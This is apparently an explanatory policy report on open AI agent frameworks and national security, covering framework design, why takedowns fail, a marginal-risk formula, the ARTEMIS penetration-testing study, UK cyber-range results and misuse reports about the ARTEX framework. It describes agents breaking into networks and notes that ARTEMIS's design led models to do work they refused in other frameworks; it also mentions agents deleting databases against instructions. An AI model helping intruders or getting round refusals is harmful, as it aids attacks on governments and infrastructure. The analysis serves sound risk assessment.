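# National security and freely available AI agent frameworks

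## What an agent framework is and how it spreads

An AI agent framework is software that lets a language model act on other computer systems. A model on its own, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, takes in text and produces text. A framework adds ordinary program code that uses the model's output to open files, query databases, send messages or start other programs, step by step, until the job is done or the attempt fails. An agent is a model and a framework working together toward a goal. Definitions vary in their details, but most people would accept the distinction in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) that conventional AI tools answer single requests, while agents plan and adapt over a long run of actions with only occasional human oversight.

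Most of what agents do is office work. Security agencies care about frameworks because agents built the same way can also break into computers, and because many frameworks are free for anyone to copy. By November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to numerous incidents involving offensive agent frameworks, according to its 1 December bulletin, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The incidents affected federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure (services a country depends on, such as power, water and telecoms).

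### The layers of a framework

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally showed that an agent framework is separate from its model when it published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files leaked. The leak exposed the framework, also called the "harness", but not the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that define the model. Anyone who copied the code therefore had a working framework without a model. Nolan notes that at least some of the product's abilities come from the harness and not from the model.

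IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives a good list of an agent's parts. The central part is the AI model. The instructions are a plain-language text that tells the model its role and its limits. The planning loop starts when the framework sends the model the goal, the instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a next step, the framework carries it out and sends back the result, and the model replies again. According to IMDA, the model does the planning, and has usually learned in training to lay out the steps of a task. The framework keeps the exchange going and does what the replies call for.

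A tool is a piece of code that does one thing, such as searching a folder or making a payment. The model can only name the tool and supply the inputs, and the framework runs it. According to *Agents of Change* (Krejsa and von Davier, 2025), Anthropic announced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for attaching tools and data, in late 2024, and other leading laboratories then adopted it. The standard spares programmers from writing a new connector for every pairing of tool and AI system. A program that offers tools in this standard form is an MCP server. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that many of the most useful servers are open-source projects maintained by untrusted third parties. An agent's abilities can therefore come from strangers' code that the framework's author has never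 seen.

Memory is whatever the framework stores and feeds back to the model later, from the last few steps to notes from last month. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent log in to accounts and services, and they determine whose authority it acts with. The last part is the machine the framework runs on. A sandbox, which is a sealed-off environment, contains the agent's mistakes, but the technology editor James Wilson told the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) that plenty of people install agents on personal laptops without any isolation.

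Suppose an official asks an agent to prepare a briefing for tomorrow's meeting with a supplier. The framework sends the model this task, along with the instructions and the tool list. The model outputs a request for the calendar entry, and the framework logs in with the official's credentials, fetches the entry and passes it back. The entry contains names, so the model requests recent email from those people. One message mentions a contract, which the model requests next. The framework retrieves the email and the contract, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. Because a stored note records that the official prefers a single page, the model drafts a one-page briefing. The framework saves the draft and logs every call.

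Unit 42 uses a similar example to distinguish hard limits from soft ones. An agent that prepares for meetings needs a tool for reading email but not one for writing it. Leaving out the writing tool is a hard limit, while telling the model not to send anything is a soft one, because models don't always follow their instructions. Many developers have lost data after writing "Do not delete the database."

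IMDA sorts agents by their action-space, which is the range of things their tools and permissions allow, and by their autonomy, which runs from a person approving every action to a person only watching. Dayos, a Singapore software company in IMDA's case studies, sets both according to the stakes. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer, diagnoses harder faults but waits for an engineer to approve the repair, and does not make security changes. Dayos chose these limits, and the technology doesn't require anyone else to adopt them. A person who downloads an open framework can usually remove the approval step and add more tools.

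Frameworks can also coordinate several agents. The agents may work in sequence, each passing its output to the next, or under a supervising agent that calls on specialist agents, or side by side as a swarm. This matters for security mostly because it lets one person run many tasks at the same time.

### General-purpose and offensive frameworks

An offensive agent framework, which is built to find and exploit security flaws, has the same structure as a general-purpose one, such as the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. The two differ mainly in their tools and instructions. Instead of a calendar and a mailbox, the offensive framework has tools that scan networks and test for weaknesses, with instructions to match. CISA calls these "agentic offensive frameworks" and names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA judges that they add speed and scale but do not change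 the techniques intruders use or the weaknesses they target.

Whether a framework is labelled offensive or general-purpose depends on what its developer included, and is a poor guide to what a user does with it. Companies pay for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and automating that work is an ordinary business. IMDA cites a multi-agent penetration tester from Amazon's cloud division as an example of sound design. ARTEX's developer described the tool as meant for authorised testing, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Anyone can also attach security tools to a general-purpose framework. A rule that covers only offensive frameworks will therefore miss some attackers and restrict some defenders, which is a common problem with dual-use goods, meaning goods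 that have both lawful and harmful uses.

### Open source and open weights

"Open" means different things for frameworks and models. A framework is open-source when its author publishes the human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that Krejsa and von Davier describe as a quantification of the model's "brain". Anyone with adequate hardware can then run the model locally, without needing a subscription or sending data to a company's servers.

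Even specialists blur the distinction between open-source and open-weight. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists Tencent's Hunyuan model as "Open-Source" in a table and calls it open-weight about a page later. This confusion is harmless in casual talk but harmful in policy, because the two kinds of openness remove different obstacles.

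ARTEX is open-source and contains no model of its own. The FBI found that it connects to outside models, including closed ones such as Claude and GPT, as well as DeepSeek and other Chinese models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports security experts' alarm that it can turn any language model into a powerful hacking tool, though "any" may be an overstatement. When the operator of an open framework uses a closed model, every step of the planning loop passes through the model company's servers, where the company can refuse requests, monitor use and check accounts. When the operator runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no outside company handles the requests. If the operator instead rents an open-weight model from a hosting firm, that firm could notice misuse.

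### Why removal does not recall the copies

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that also holds the history of every change. The best-known site for hosting repositories is GitHub. Anyone can download a public repository to a private computer. A GitHub user can also fork it, which creates a separate copy under that user's account, with its own settings. A mirror is a copy on another site. Open-source developers routinely copy projects in these ways, and most people who fork a project want to fix or adapt something.

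GitHub is designed so that copies of a public repository, called forks, can outlive the original. According to GitHub's *Forks*, if the owner deletes a public repository, an active public fork replaces it as the parent of the other forks. If the owner makes the repository private, the public forks stay public. A legal order to disable the original under the DMCA, the US copyright law that lets owners demand the removal of copied work, does not automatically apply to the forks either. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that this is because forks belong to other people, who may have altered them heavily or may have a lawful use for them. GitHub also cannot remove copies on private computers or other companies' sites.

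Anthropic tested these limits after the Claude Code leak. The code spread across GitHub within hours, before the company could delete the original, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. Anthropic then sent copyright notices that temporarily disabled 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate forks of its own public Claude Code repository. Within hours it narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, according to the IPKat blog post *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. Anthropic also had a strong legal position, since it owned the code and had given nobody permission to copy it. By contrast, the author of an open-source framework has already given everyone that permission and generally cannot take it back from those who relied on it.

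After ARTEX's developer withdrew the repository on 8 October 2026, the FBI still found the framework in community forks, localised versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. Withdrawal does very little about copies already in circulation. It probably has some effect on a project's future, because newcomers have to look harder for a copy, and a copy that nobody maintains will fall behind as models and tools change.

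In every case so far, people did the copying. Liu and colleagues use the term "self-replication" for an agent installing a working replica of itself on another machine without human supervision, which is a separate subject.

### What the popularity counts measure

When news reports give a number for how far a framework has spread, it is usually one of three, most often its count of GitHub stars. A GitHub user can star a project with one click, to bookmark it or show approval, without downloading or running the program. OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, gained over 85,000 stars in a single week, by Unit 42's count. ARTEX had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 after ten weeks. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, gained more than forty times as many stars, but ARTEX was the one that prompted an FBI notice.

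Fork counts are a slightly better measure of use, since a fork is at least a copy. They still leave out private downloads and mirrors, and they include many copies that nobody ever runs. In the Claude Code episode, 97 of the 8,100 repositories that became unavailable remained in the narrowed request, which gives a sense of how inaccurate fork counts can be.

The third number comes from scanning the internet for servers that show a framework's console, the web page from which an operator controls it. This is the closest available measure of how many copies are running. The FBI cited more than 1,600 visible ARTEX consoles in early November and thought the true number of installations was likely to be much higher, because scanners cannot detect consoles behind firewalls. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Hacker News, gives 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the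 developer's withdrawal. Both figures can be right, because the larger one comes from scans between June and late November and may well include consoles since switched off.

Nine in ten consoles appeared after the withdrawal, which is good evidence that the withdrawal did not stop the spread but much weaker evidence about attacks. Security researchers and companies' own testing teams also run ARTEX, and some of the autumn's growth may be defenders installing it because of the publicity. Consoles are also often visible by mistake. Krebs on Security describes how the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of misconfigured OpenClaw servers, open to anyone, in a cursory search. A scan of this kind finds careless operators much more easily than a competent intelligence service. Counts of stars, forks or consoles do not measure how many break-ins occurred or how many would have happened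 anyway.

A government has to judge whether the free circulation of these frameworks makes its country less secure, by how much, and whether any control would do less harm than it prevents. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. This depends first on how much a framework adds to a model that is available anyway. Estimating it also requires judging how reliable the public reports of misuse are and who gains from a release. A state with trained hackers and a small criminal group lack different things, and the governments and utilities under attack have begun to run frameworks themselves. If released copies cannot be recalled, the government then needs to work out where else someone could refuse, slow or observe a harmful use, whether at the code host, the model company or the hosting firm, through the law, or in the target's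 own defences. It can choose between controls only after it has answered these questions, and each control will also affect people who use the same software for honest work.

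## Measuring what a framework adds to the model it runs

### Marginal risk since 2024

Marginal risk entered AI policy through a debate about open-weight models. Opponents of release pointed out that such a model could help someone write a phishing email or find a software flaw, and supporters replied that a search engine or a closed model could do the same. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the risk that a release adds. The assessor describes who would attack what and how, then the risk that exists without the release, and then the defences that already reduce that risk. The assessor then looks for evidence that the release adds risk, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and records the assumptions and uncertainty. By this standard, the research of the time was too limited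 to show how much open models added to the risk of cyberattacks.

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in its July 2024 report on open-weight models, comparing them with closed models and other existing technology. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it.

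Both works are about model weights. Their steps also apply to frameworks, but it is harder to choose what to compare a framework with. Suppose the threat is a criminal group breaking into a town's water utility. Without the new framework, the group might use an older tool such as Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing product that criminals also use. It might also attach security tools to a general-purpose framework, or download an offensive framework released last year. The new framework may look dangerous compared with Cobalt Strike but trivial compared with last year's offensive framework.

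The models available for comparison have also improved since 2024. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A framework released today can therefore run a much stronger free model than those considered in the 2024 studies, so their findings about existing risk are now mainly of historical interest.

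The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the problem with a rising baseline as a "boiling frog" scenario. If each release adds only a little risk to the one before, every release passes the test, but the total can still grow to a level nobody would have accepted at the start. The report's remedy is for companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk beforehand and measure each addition against it. This is a real concern for offensive frameworks, since CISA named five of them in one bulletin.

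The evidence is also thin. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models. The document advises developers to retest a model whenever its tool use or agent abilities change. This is sensible, but a framework built by someone else can change what a model can do long after its release, and the developer may never learn of it.

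### A formula for added harm

A simple formula makes the comparison explicit:

added harm = (attempts × success rate × damage, with the framework) − (attempts × success rate × damage, without it) − benefit to defenders

Attempts are the number of attacks in a year, the success rate is the share of those attacks that get in, and damage is the average loss from a successful attack. The benefit to defenders is what they save by running the framework on their own systems, excluding savings already counted in the other terms. For example, if an attack fails because a utility used the framework to find and fix a vulnerability, the lower success rate already reflects that gain.

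The numbers in this example are invented. Without the framework, attackers try to break into a group of well-patched companies 200 times a year. They succeed 2% of the time, and each break-in costs $500,000, so four break-ins cost $2 million. With the framework, attempts rise tenfold to 2,000. Most of the extra attempts try known weaknesses that these companies have already fixed, so the overall success rate falls to 0.25%. That gives five break-ins, one more than before, at a total cost of $2.5 million. If defenders save $300,000 by using the framework themselves, the added harm is the $500,000 increase in losses minus those savings, or $200,000.

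Suppose instead that the companies patch slowly and the success rate stays at 2%. Then 2,000 attempts produce 40 break-ins and $20 million of damage, and the added harm is $17.7 million. A count of attempts is therefore of very little use without data on how well the targets were maintained and how many attempts worked.

Real values for these terms are scarce. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still expected attacks to grow, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. In the formula, that growth would be an increase in attempts. The patches should lower the success rate, at least where people install them.

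The formula also requires separating the framework's contribution from the model's, which means seeing the same model at work in a different framework.

### The ARTEMIS study

The best published comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, built a new framework called ARTEMIS (a different program from ARTEX) and compared it with ten security professionals and six existing agents on a live network.

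The target was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 computers and other connected devices in 12 subnetworks. The university scanned it for weaknesses every month and enforced strict rules on patching. Each participant received an account with a student's permissions. The professionals earned a flat $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The researchers scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and severity, with eight points for a critical weakness and one for an informational finding. Demonstrating that a weakness could be exploited earned more points than confirming that the conditions for it were present.

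The six existing agents came from five frameworks. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents, while CyAgent, Incalmo and MAPTA come from security research. CyAgent counts as two agents because it ran with two different models.

ARTEMIS has a supervising agent that divides up the work and starts as many subordinate agents as it needs. The framework writes each of them new instructions suited to its task. A separate component then tries to reproduce every finding before submitting it, to weed out duplicates and false alarms. ARTEMIS also keeps a task list and notes, and it periodically summarises its progress, clears the model's working text and resumes from the summary. This let it run for 16 hours, of which the researchers counted the first ten. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the subordinate agents and a mixture of models from Anthropic,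 OpenAI and Google as supervisors.

| Participant | Model | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | none | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS | mixed supervisors, Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

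The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo found nothing and do not appear in the ranking. The agents submitted many more false findings than the professionals did. Eight of the professionals submitted none, and the other two submitted one each. False findings made up 18% of the mixed-model version's submissions and 45% of the GPT-5 version's.

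Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5, came seventh and was wrong nearly half the time. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a person. The $18 and $59 figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the time of the research team member who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them. An intruder wouldn't pay for that supervision and could tolerate false findings better than a paying client would, so the cheap version may be more attractive to a criminal than to a testing company.

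The agents' main advantage was doing many things at once. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately assigned a subordinate agent to it, and up to eight could run at a time. One of the strongest professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on, while the best professionals used it to get further in. It also handled graphical interfaces badly, and so missed a critical flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, which suggests it was better at exploiting flaws than at noticing them.

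The ranking is more a case study than a measurement. The samples were too small for statistical tests, the best professional had begun exploring before receiving an official machine, and most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The study gives some indication of two terms in the formula, the success rate and the cost of an attempt, but none of the damage or of the success rate against a security team that is trying to stop the intruder.

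### The same model in different frameworks

Five of the frameworks ran the same model, GPT-5, and the choice of framework evidently made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, which put it in the middle of the professional field, but only 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. It stalled at an early stage in Incalmo and refused the task in MAPTA.

How much ARTEMIS added depends on the comparison. It scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent but only about 40% higher than Codex, a programming agent that OpenAI did not design for breaking into networks. Most of the lead over Codex came from points for technical difficulty, where ARTEMIS scored 24.2 and Codex 12.6. Their severity scores were close, at 29 and 26. Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficult findings, whereas ordinary penetration testing favours weaknesses that are easy to exploit. Many intruders presumably prefer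 easy weaknesses too, and for them the gain over an ordinary programming agent would be smaller than the gap in total scores.

ARTEMIS did better partly because it worked for longer. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS continued for the full ten hours. Its features for taking notes and resuming work probably explain much of that difference, but they made almost no difference on short problems. On Cybench, a set of self-contained hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. Changing the model within CyAgent had a larger effect, with success ranging from 22.5% with OpenAI's small o3-mini model to 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge to a model but improves its planning and execution on a large, messy network.

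They also attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS versions to the strength of the models. This is harder to accept fully, because Claude Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 by only 4.2 points in CyAgent, while the ARTEMIS version that used Claude led the other by 42. The mixture of supervising models may account for much of that gap, or a better framework may reveal differences between models that a poor one hides. There were too few runs to tell which explanation is right.

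A framework can also change whether a model refuses a task. Claude Code and MAPTA declined the task, but ARTEMIS met no refusals when it used the same underlying models. The researchers attributed this directly to the framework's design and instructions. A framework may therefore add to harm without making a model more skilful, because the model does work in it that it would decline elsewhere.

### Newer models on the UK institute's test networks

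The ARTEMIS study used models from 2025. The UK institute has more recent evidence on what happens when the model changes. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has an AI agent try to break into them. An attack on an earlier range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 hosts, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

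In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. In three of ten attempts, the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete an attack on one of the institute's ranges, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

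The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The five hours in the title refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

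Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier for the models. The institute had OpenAI's safeguards switched off, and no security team was watching. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, though no passwords, so they effectively started as an intruder who already has a foothold. But the error doesn't explain why two models always succeeded and a third never did.

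Differences between models on single tasks were much smaller. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks, and 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But small differences can decide whether a long attack succeeds. If an attack has 32 steps and every one must work without retries, an agent that succeeds at each step 94% of the time completes the attack about 14% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack about 72% of the time. A better model can provide that extra reliability, and so can a framework that keeps track of the work and retries after a failure.

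This makes it difficult to credit the whole Zero Energy result to the models. The comparison isolates the model only if all three ran in the same framework with the same budget. According to Thesis9, the institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the fragments of text that companies use to measure a model's work) or different prompting. The framework is largely responsible for prompting and for keeping a long run on course. In its study of open-weight models, the institute likewise could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. A better framework would help much more with the second problem.

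Even so, as of late 2026, the model seems to affect performance more than the framework does. In the ARTEMIS study, changing the framework moved GPT-5 from the bottom of the ranking to the middle. On Zero Energy, one company's models went from complete failure to complete success in less than six months. The exact proportions are unreliable because the two tests had different targets and scoring.

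The newer models' lead may be smaller against a defended network. Irregular measured 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks about avoiding detection, and found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zero Energy had automated controls but nobody to respond to an alarm, so it could not test how well the models avoid detection.

### Whether models will write their own frameworks

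If the model matters most, limits on frameworks may become less useful over time. The argument is that a framework is ordinary software and strong models write software well. Anyone with access to a strong model could have it write a framework, so removing the published ones would achieve little.

Zero Energy offers some support. The Astra models formed and tested hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools during the attack, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. But building a tool during a job is a smaller task than building the framework that runs the job, and the models were already working inside an agent setup the institute had given them. This shows that a framework's ready-made tools are becoming less important. It is weaker evidence about the planning loop, the notes and the supervision, the parts that seem to have helped ARTEMIS.

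Those parts are not hard to describe, however, and most are not specific to hacking. Lin and colleagues took the task list, the notes and the summaries from existing programming agents. A company that blocks its model from writing attack software would have little reason to block it from writing a program that keeps notes and delegates tasks. Someone could have a strong closed model write the general parts and then run them with an open-weight model, where the company could not monitor their use.

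Lin and colleagues argued that releasing ARTEMIS added only minimal risk, partly because such tools are easy to create and other frameworks were already available. Their own results fit poorly with this argument. Three of the five existing frameworks they tested found nothing, and only one of the others beat any of the professionals. If ARTEMIS was an advance on what people could already download, its release added some risk, at least for a while. The researchers had other reasons for publishing, including that many defenders cannot afford human testers or get access to closed commercial tools. Those reasons belong in the formula as a benefit to defenders, but they don't reduce the added risk.

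A better model may not need its framework less. In the ARTEMIS study, the better model may have benefited more. Switching from CyAgent to ARTEMIS raised GPT-5's score by about 34 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by about 72, though Claude Sonnet 4 had help from the other supervising models. A direct test would run old and new models through the same frameworks, including a bare planning loop, on the same network. Lin and colleagues list comparisons across frameworks and models as future work.

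Until someone does this, the argument is probably right about the direction but unproven about the speed. A limit on one framework delays people who can neither find a copy nor build a substitute, and that group shrinks as models improve. It still includes people whose only model is too weak to write a good framework but could run one. How long they go without a stronger model depends largely on open-weight releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open-weight model between March and June 2027. The institute cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the largest recent jumps.

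## Weighing public reports of misuse, with ARTEX as the example

Laboratory tests can show what a framework adds to a model, but the formula for added harm also requires figures from real intrusions: how many attempts people made, how many worked and what they cost. Most of the public figures come from security companies, government notices and the news reports that repeat them. ARTEX is the best-documented case so far. It is also a good case for practising how to read such reports, because some of its best-known figures changed meaning as they passed from one publication to the next.

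### The record from July to December 2026

ARTEX divides an intrusion between planner and worker agents, according to *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) by Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco. An operator enters a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records their findings and progress in a shared graph that links each discovery to the others. The operator has little to do once the job is running. ARTEMIS, the research framework from the university test, splits its work in much the same way.

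A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, and the FBI says people were misusing it by August. Between late September and early October, an intruder broke into several South Korean financial firms, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The FBI says the intruder took the personal information of about 67,000 people. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike published its investigation, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

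The developer withdrew the project the next day. In a statement quoted in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with ARTEX and said the project would become closed-source, with no further public versions.

Four more publications shaped public understanding. Microsoft published *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) on 21 October, blaming a group it calls Storm-0940 for an attack through ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Google followed on 30 October with *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for defenders. The FBI issued its first notice on 13 November and a second, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on 5 December.

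Sources differ even on simple facts such as the release date. In a November article, Greig gives August, while the FBI and Cisco Talos give July. July is probably right, because the FBI estimated that ARTEX collected its GitHub stars within ten weeks, and ten weeks before the withdrawal was 30 July. Someone who noticed a late July release a few days later could easily have dated it to August.

The withdrawal date is also slightly uncertain. The FBI says the repository went offline on 8 October, whereas Greig dates the developer's statement to that day and says the removal happened "eventually". A gap of a few days would not matter much, except when counting the copies that appeared after the removal.

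### What the FBI saw and what it cites

The FBI's first notice is largely a digest of company reports. Most of its factual claims have footnotes, which cite at least ten sources, and its main figures match those that CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the scanning company Censys had published over the previous five weeks. The FBI may have checked these figures before repeating them, and it presumably knows things it does not publish. But a reader who treats Microsoft's report and the FBI's notice as separate evidence for the same figure is probably counting Microsoft's report twice.

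The December notice contains more of the FBI's own evidence. Its advice on distinguishing ARTEX from other AI-driven activity draws on reports to the FBI and on the bureau's investigations. But it gives no figures for victims, successful intrusions or losses, so it is much better evidence that such attacks are happening than of how common they are. The FBI also warns that intruders can alter the traces their tools leave, and that a network address used in an attack may later belong to someone harmless. Even the FBI therefore needs some judgement to identify ARTEX in a particular intrusion.

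The two notices give start dates for the attacks that appear to conflict. The first dates ARTEX campaigns from at least August, while the second dates campaigns using ARTEX and other frameworks from at least October. The second group includes the ARTEX campaigns, so it can't have started later than they did. The October date presumably refers to the newer activity that prompted the update. Both notices also use the term "super intelligence", which is the FBI's label for AI in general, not a finding about how capable these agents are.

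Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, wrote the report to help organisations prevent and clean up such intrusions, so it is a better source of advice than of statistics. In September the same threat researchers had described the more advanced attackers as beginning to move from simple prompting to agents. By the end of October Google was presenting ARTEX and similar frameworks as "a new paradigm". The ConnectWise and South Korean cases had become public in between, which gave Google some basis for the stronger language, but a few weeks of cases is a short record to support it.

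### The South Korean breaches

The evidence that an intruder used ARTEX against South Korean firms is unusually good. CrowdStrike found a server where the intruder had left directories open to anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, the directories held ARTEX configuration files and Claude Code session histories. The targets in these records overlapped with those named in earlier reports of the breaches, which allowed a high-confidence link between the records and the breaches.

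Scans by Censys provided some separate support, indicating that the ARTEX installation in question had been visible on the public internet, as Сизов (2026) reported for a Ukrainian technology site in *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті*. Investigators rarely read an intruder's own working files, and it is rarer still for a second company to have noticed the same machine independently.

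These records are much weaker evidence of how much difference ARTEX made. The intruder was also running Claude Code sessions with several different models, and might have broken into some or all of the same firms without ARTEX. This is a realistic possibility, because in the ARTEMIS study an ordinary programming agent reached nearly three quarters of the purpose-built framework's score with the same model. The figure of 67,000 people describes the whole campaign, so it should not go into the formula as harm that ARTEX added.

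The figure also counts people whose information left the firms, whether or not they lost money. The FBI supports it with three footnotes and does not claim to have counted anyone itself. Such figures usually come from the breached firms or their regulators.

The intruder's motive is unclear. The FBI calls the attacks "financially motivated", but according to Bot Mutiny, the intruder's records contained no specific plan to make money. Both could be true, since someone may steal bank data first and look for a buyer later. Still, the records are more direct evidence than the FBI's summary, and they do not establish a motive.

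Reports of the suspect's identity show how confidence can grow in the retelling. According to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026), CrowdStrike found personal details pointing to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province but could not confirm the link. The Straits Times kept that doubt in its 8 October headline, *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). A day later, Claims Journal reported the same finding with "likely" instead of "may be" in its headline, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). CrowdStrike's own title still called the intruder unknown.

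### Whether intruders entered 2,250 customer systems

The most widely repeated number about ARTEX comes from the ConnectWise attack. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service helps protect data that companies keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, which requires standing permission to enter their accounts. Intruders stole credentials belonging to the service and used them to try to enter its customers' systems. This is a supply-chain compromise, in which an intruder goes through a supplier to reach its customers. Microsoft calls each customer's separate space in Microsoft 365 a tenant.

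In its notice of 13 November, the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. Three weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) had reported the same figure as attempted sign-ins, which is a very different claim because an attempt can fail.

The earlier wording is more reliable because the figure came from Microsoft, which was counting attempts. The confusion may have started with Microsoft's own phrasing. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes the company's researchers as writing that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" those tenants, which a hurried reader could take to mean that the group got in. By the next morning, a headline was circulating that an AI agent had "hacked" all of them, and *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to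 Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (Windows Forum, 2026) pointed out that Microsoft's report made a narrower claim.

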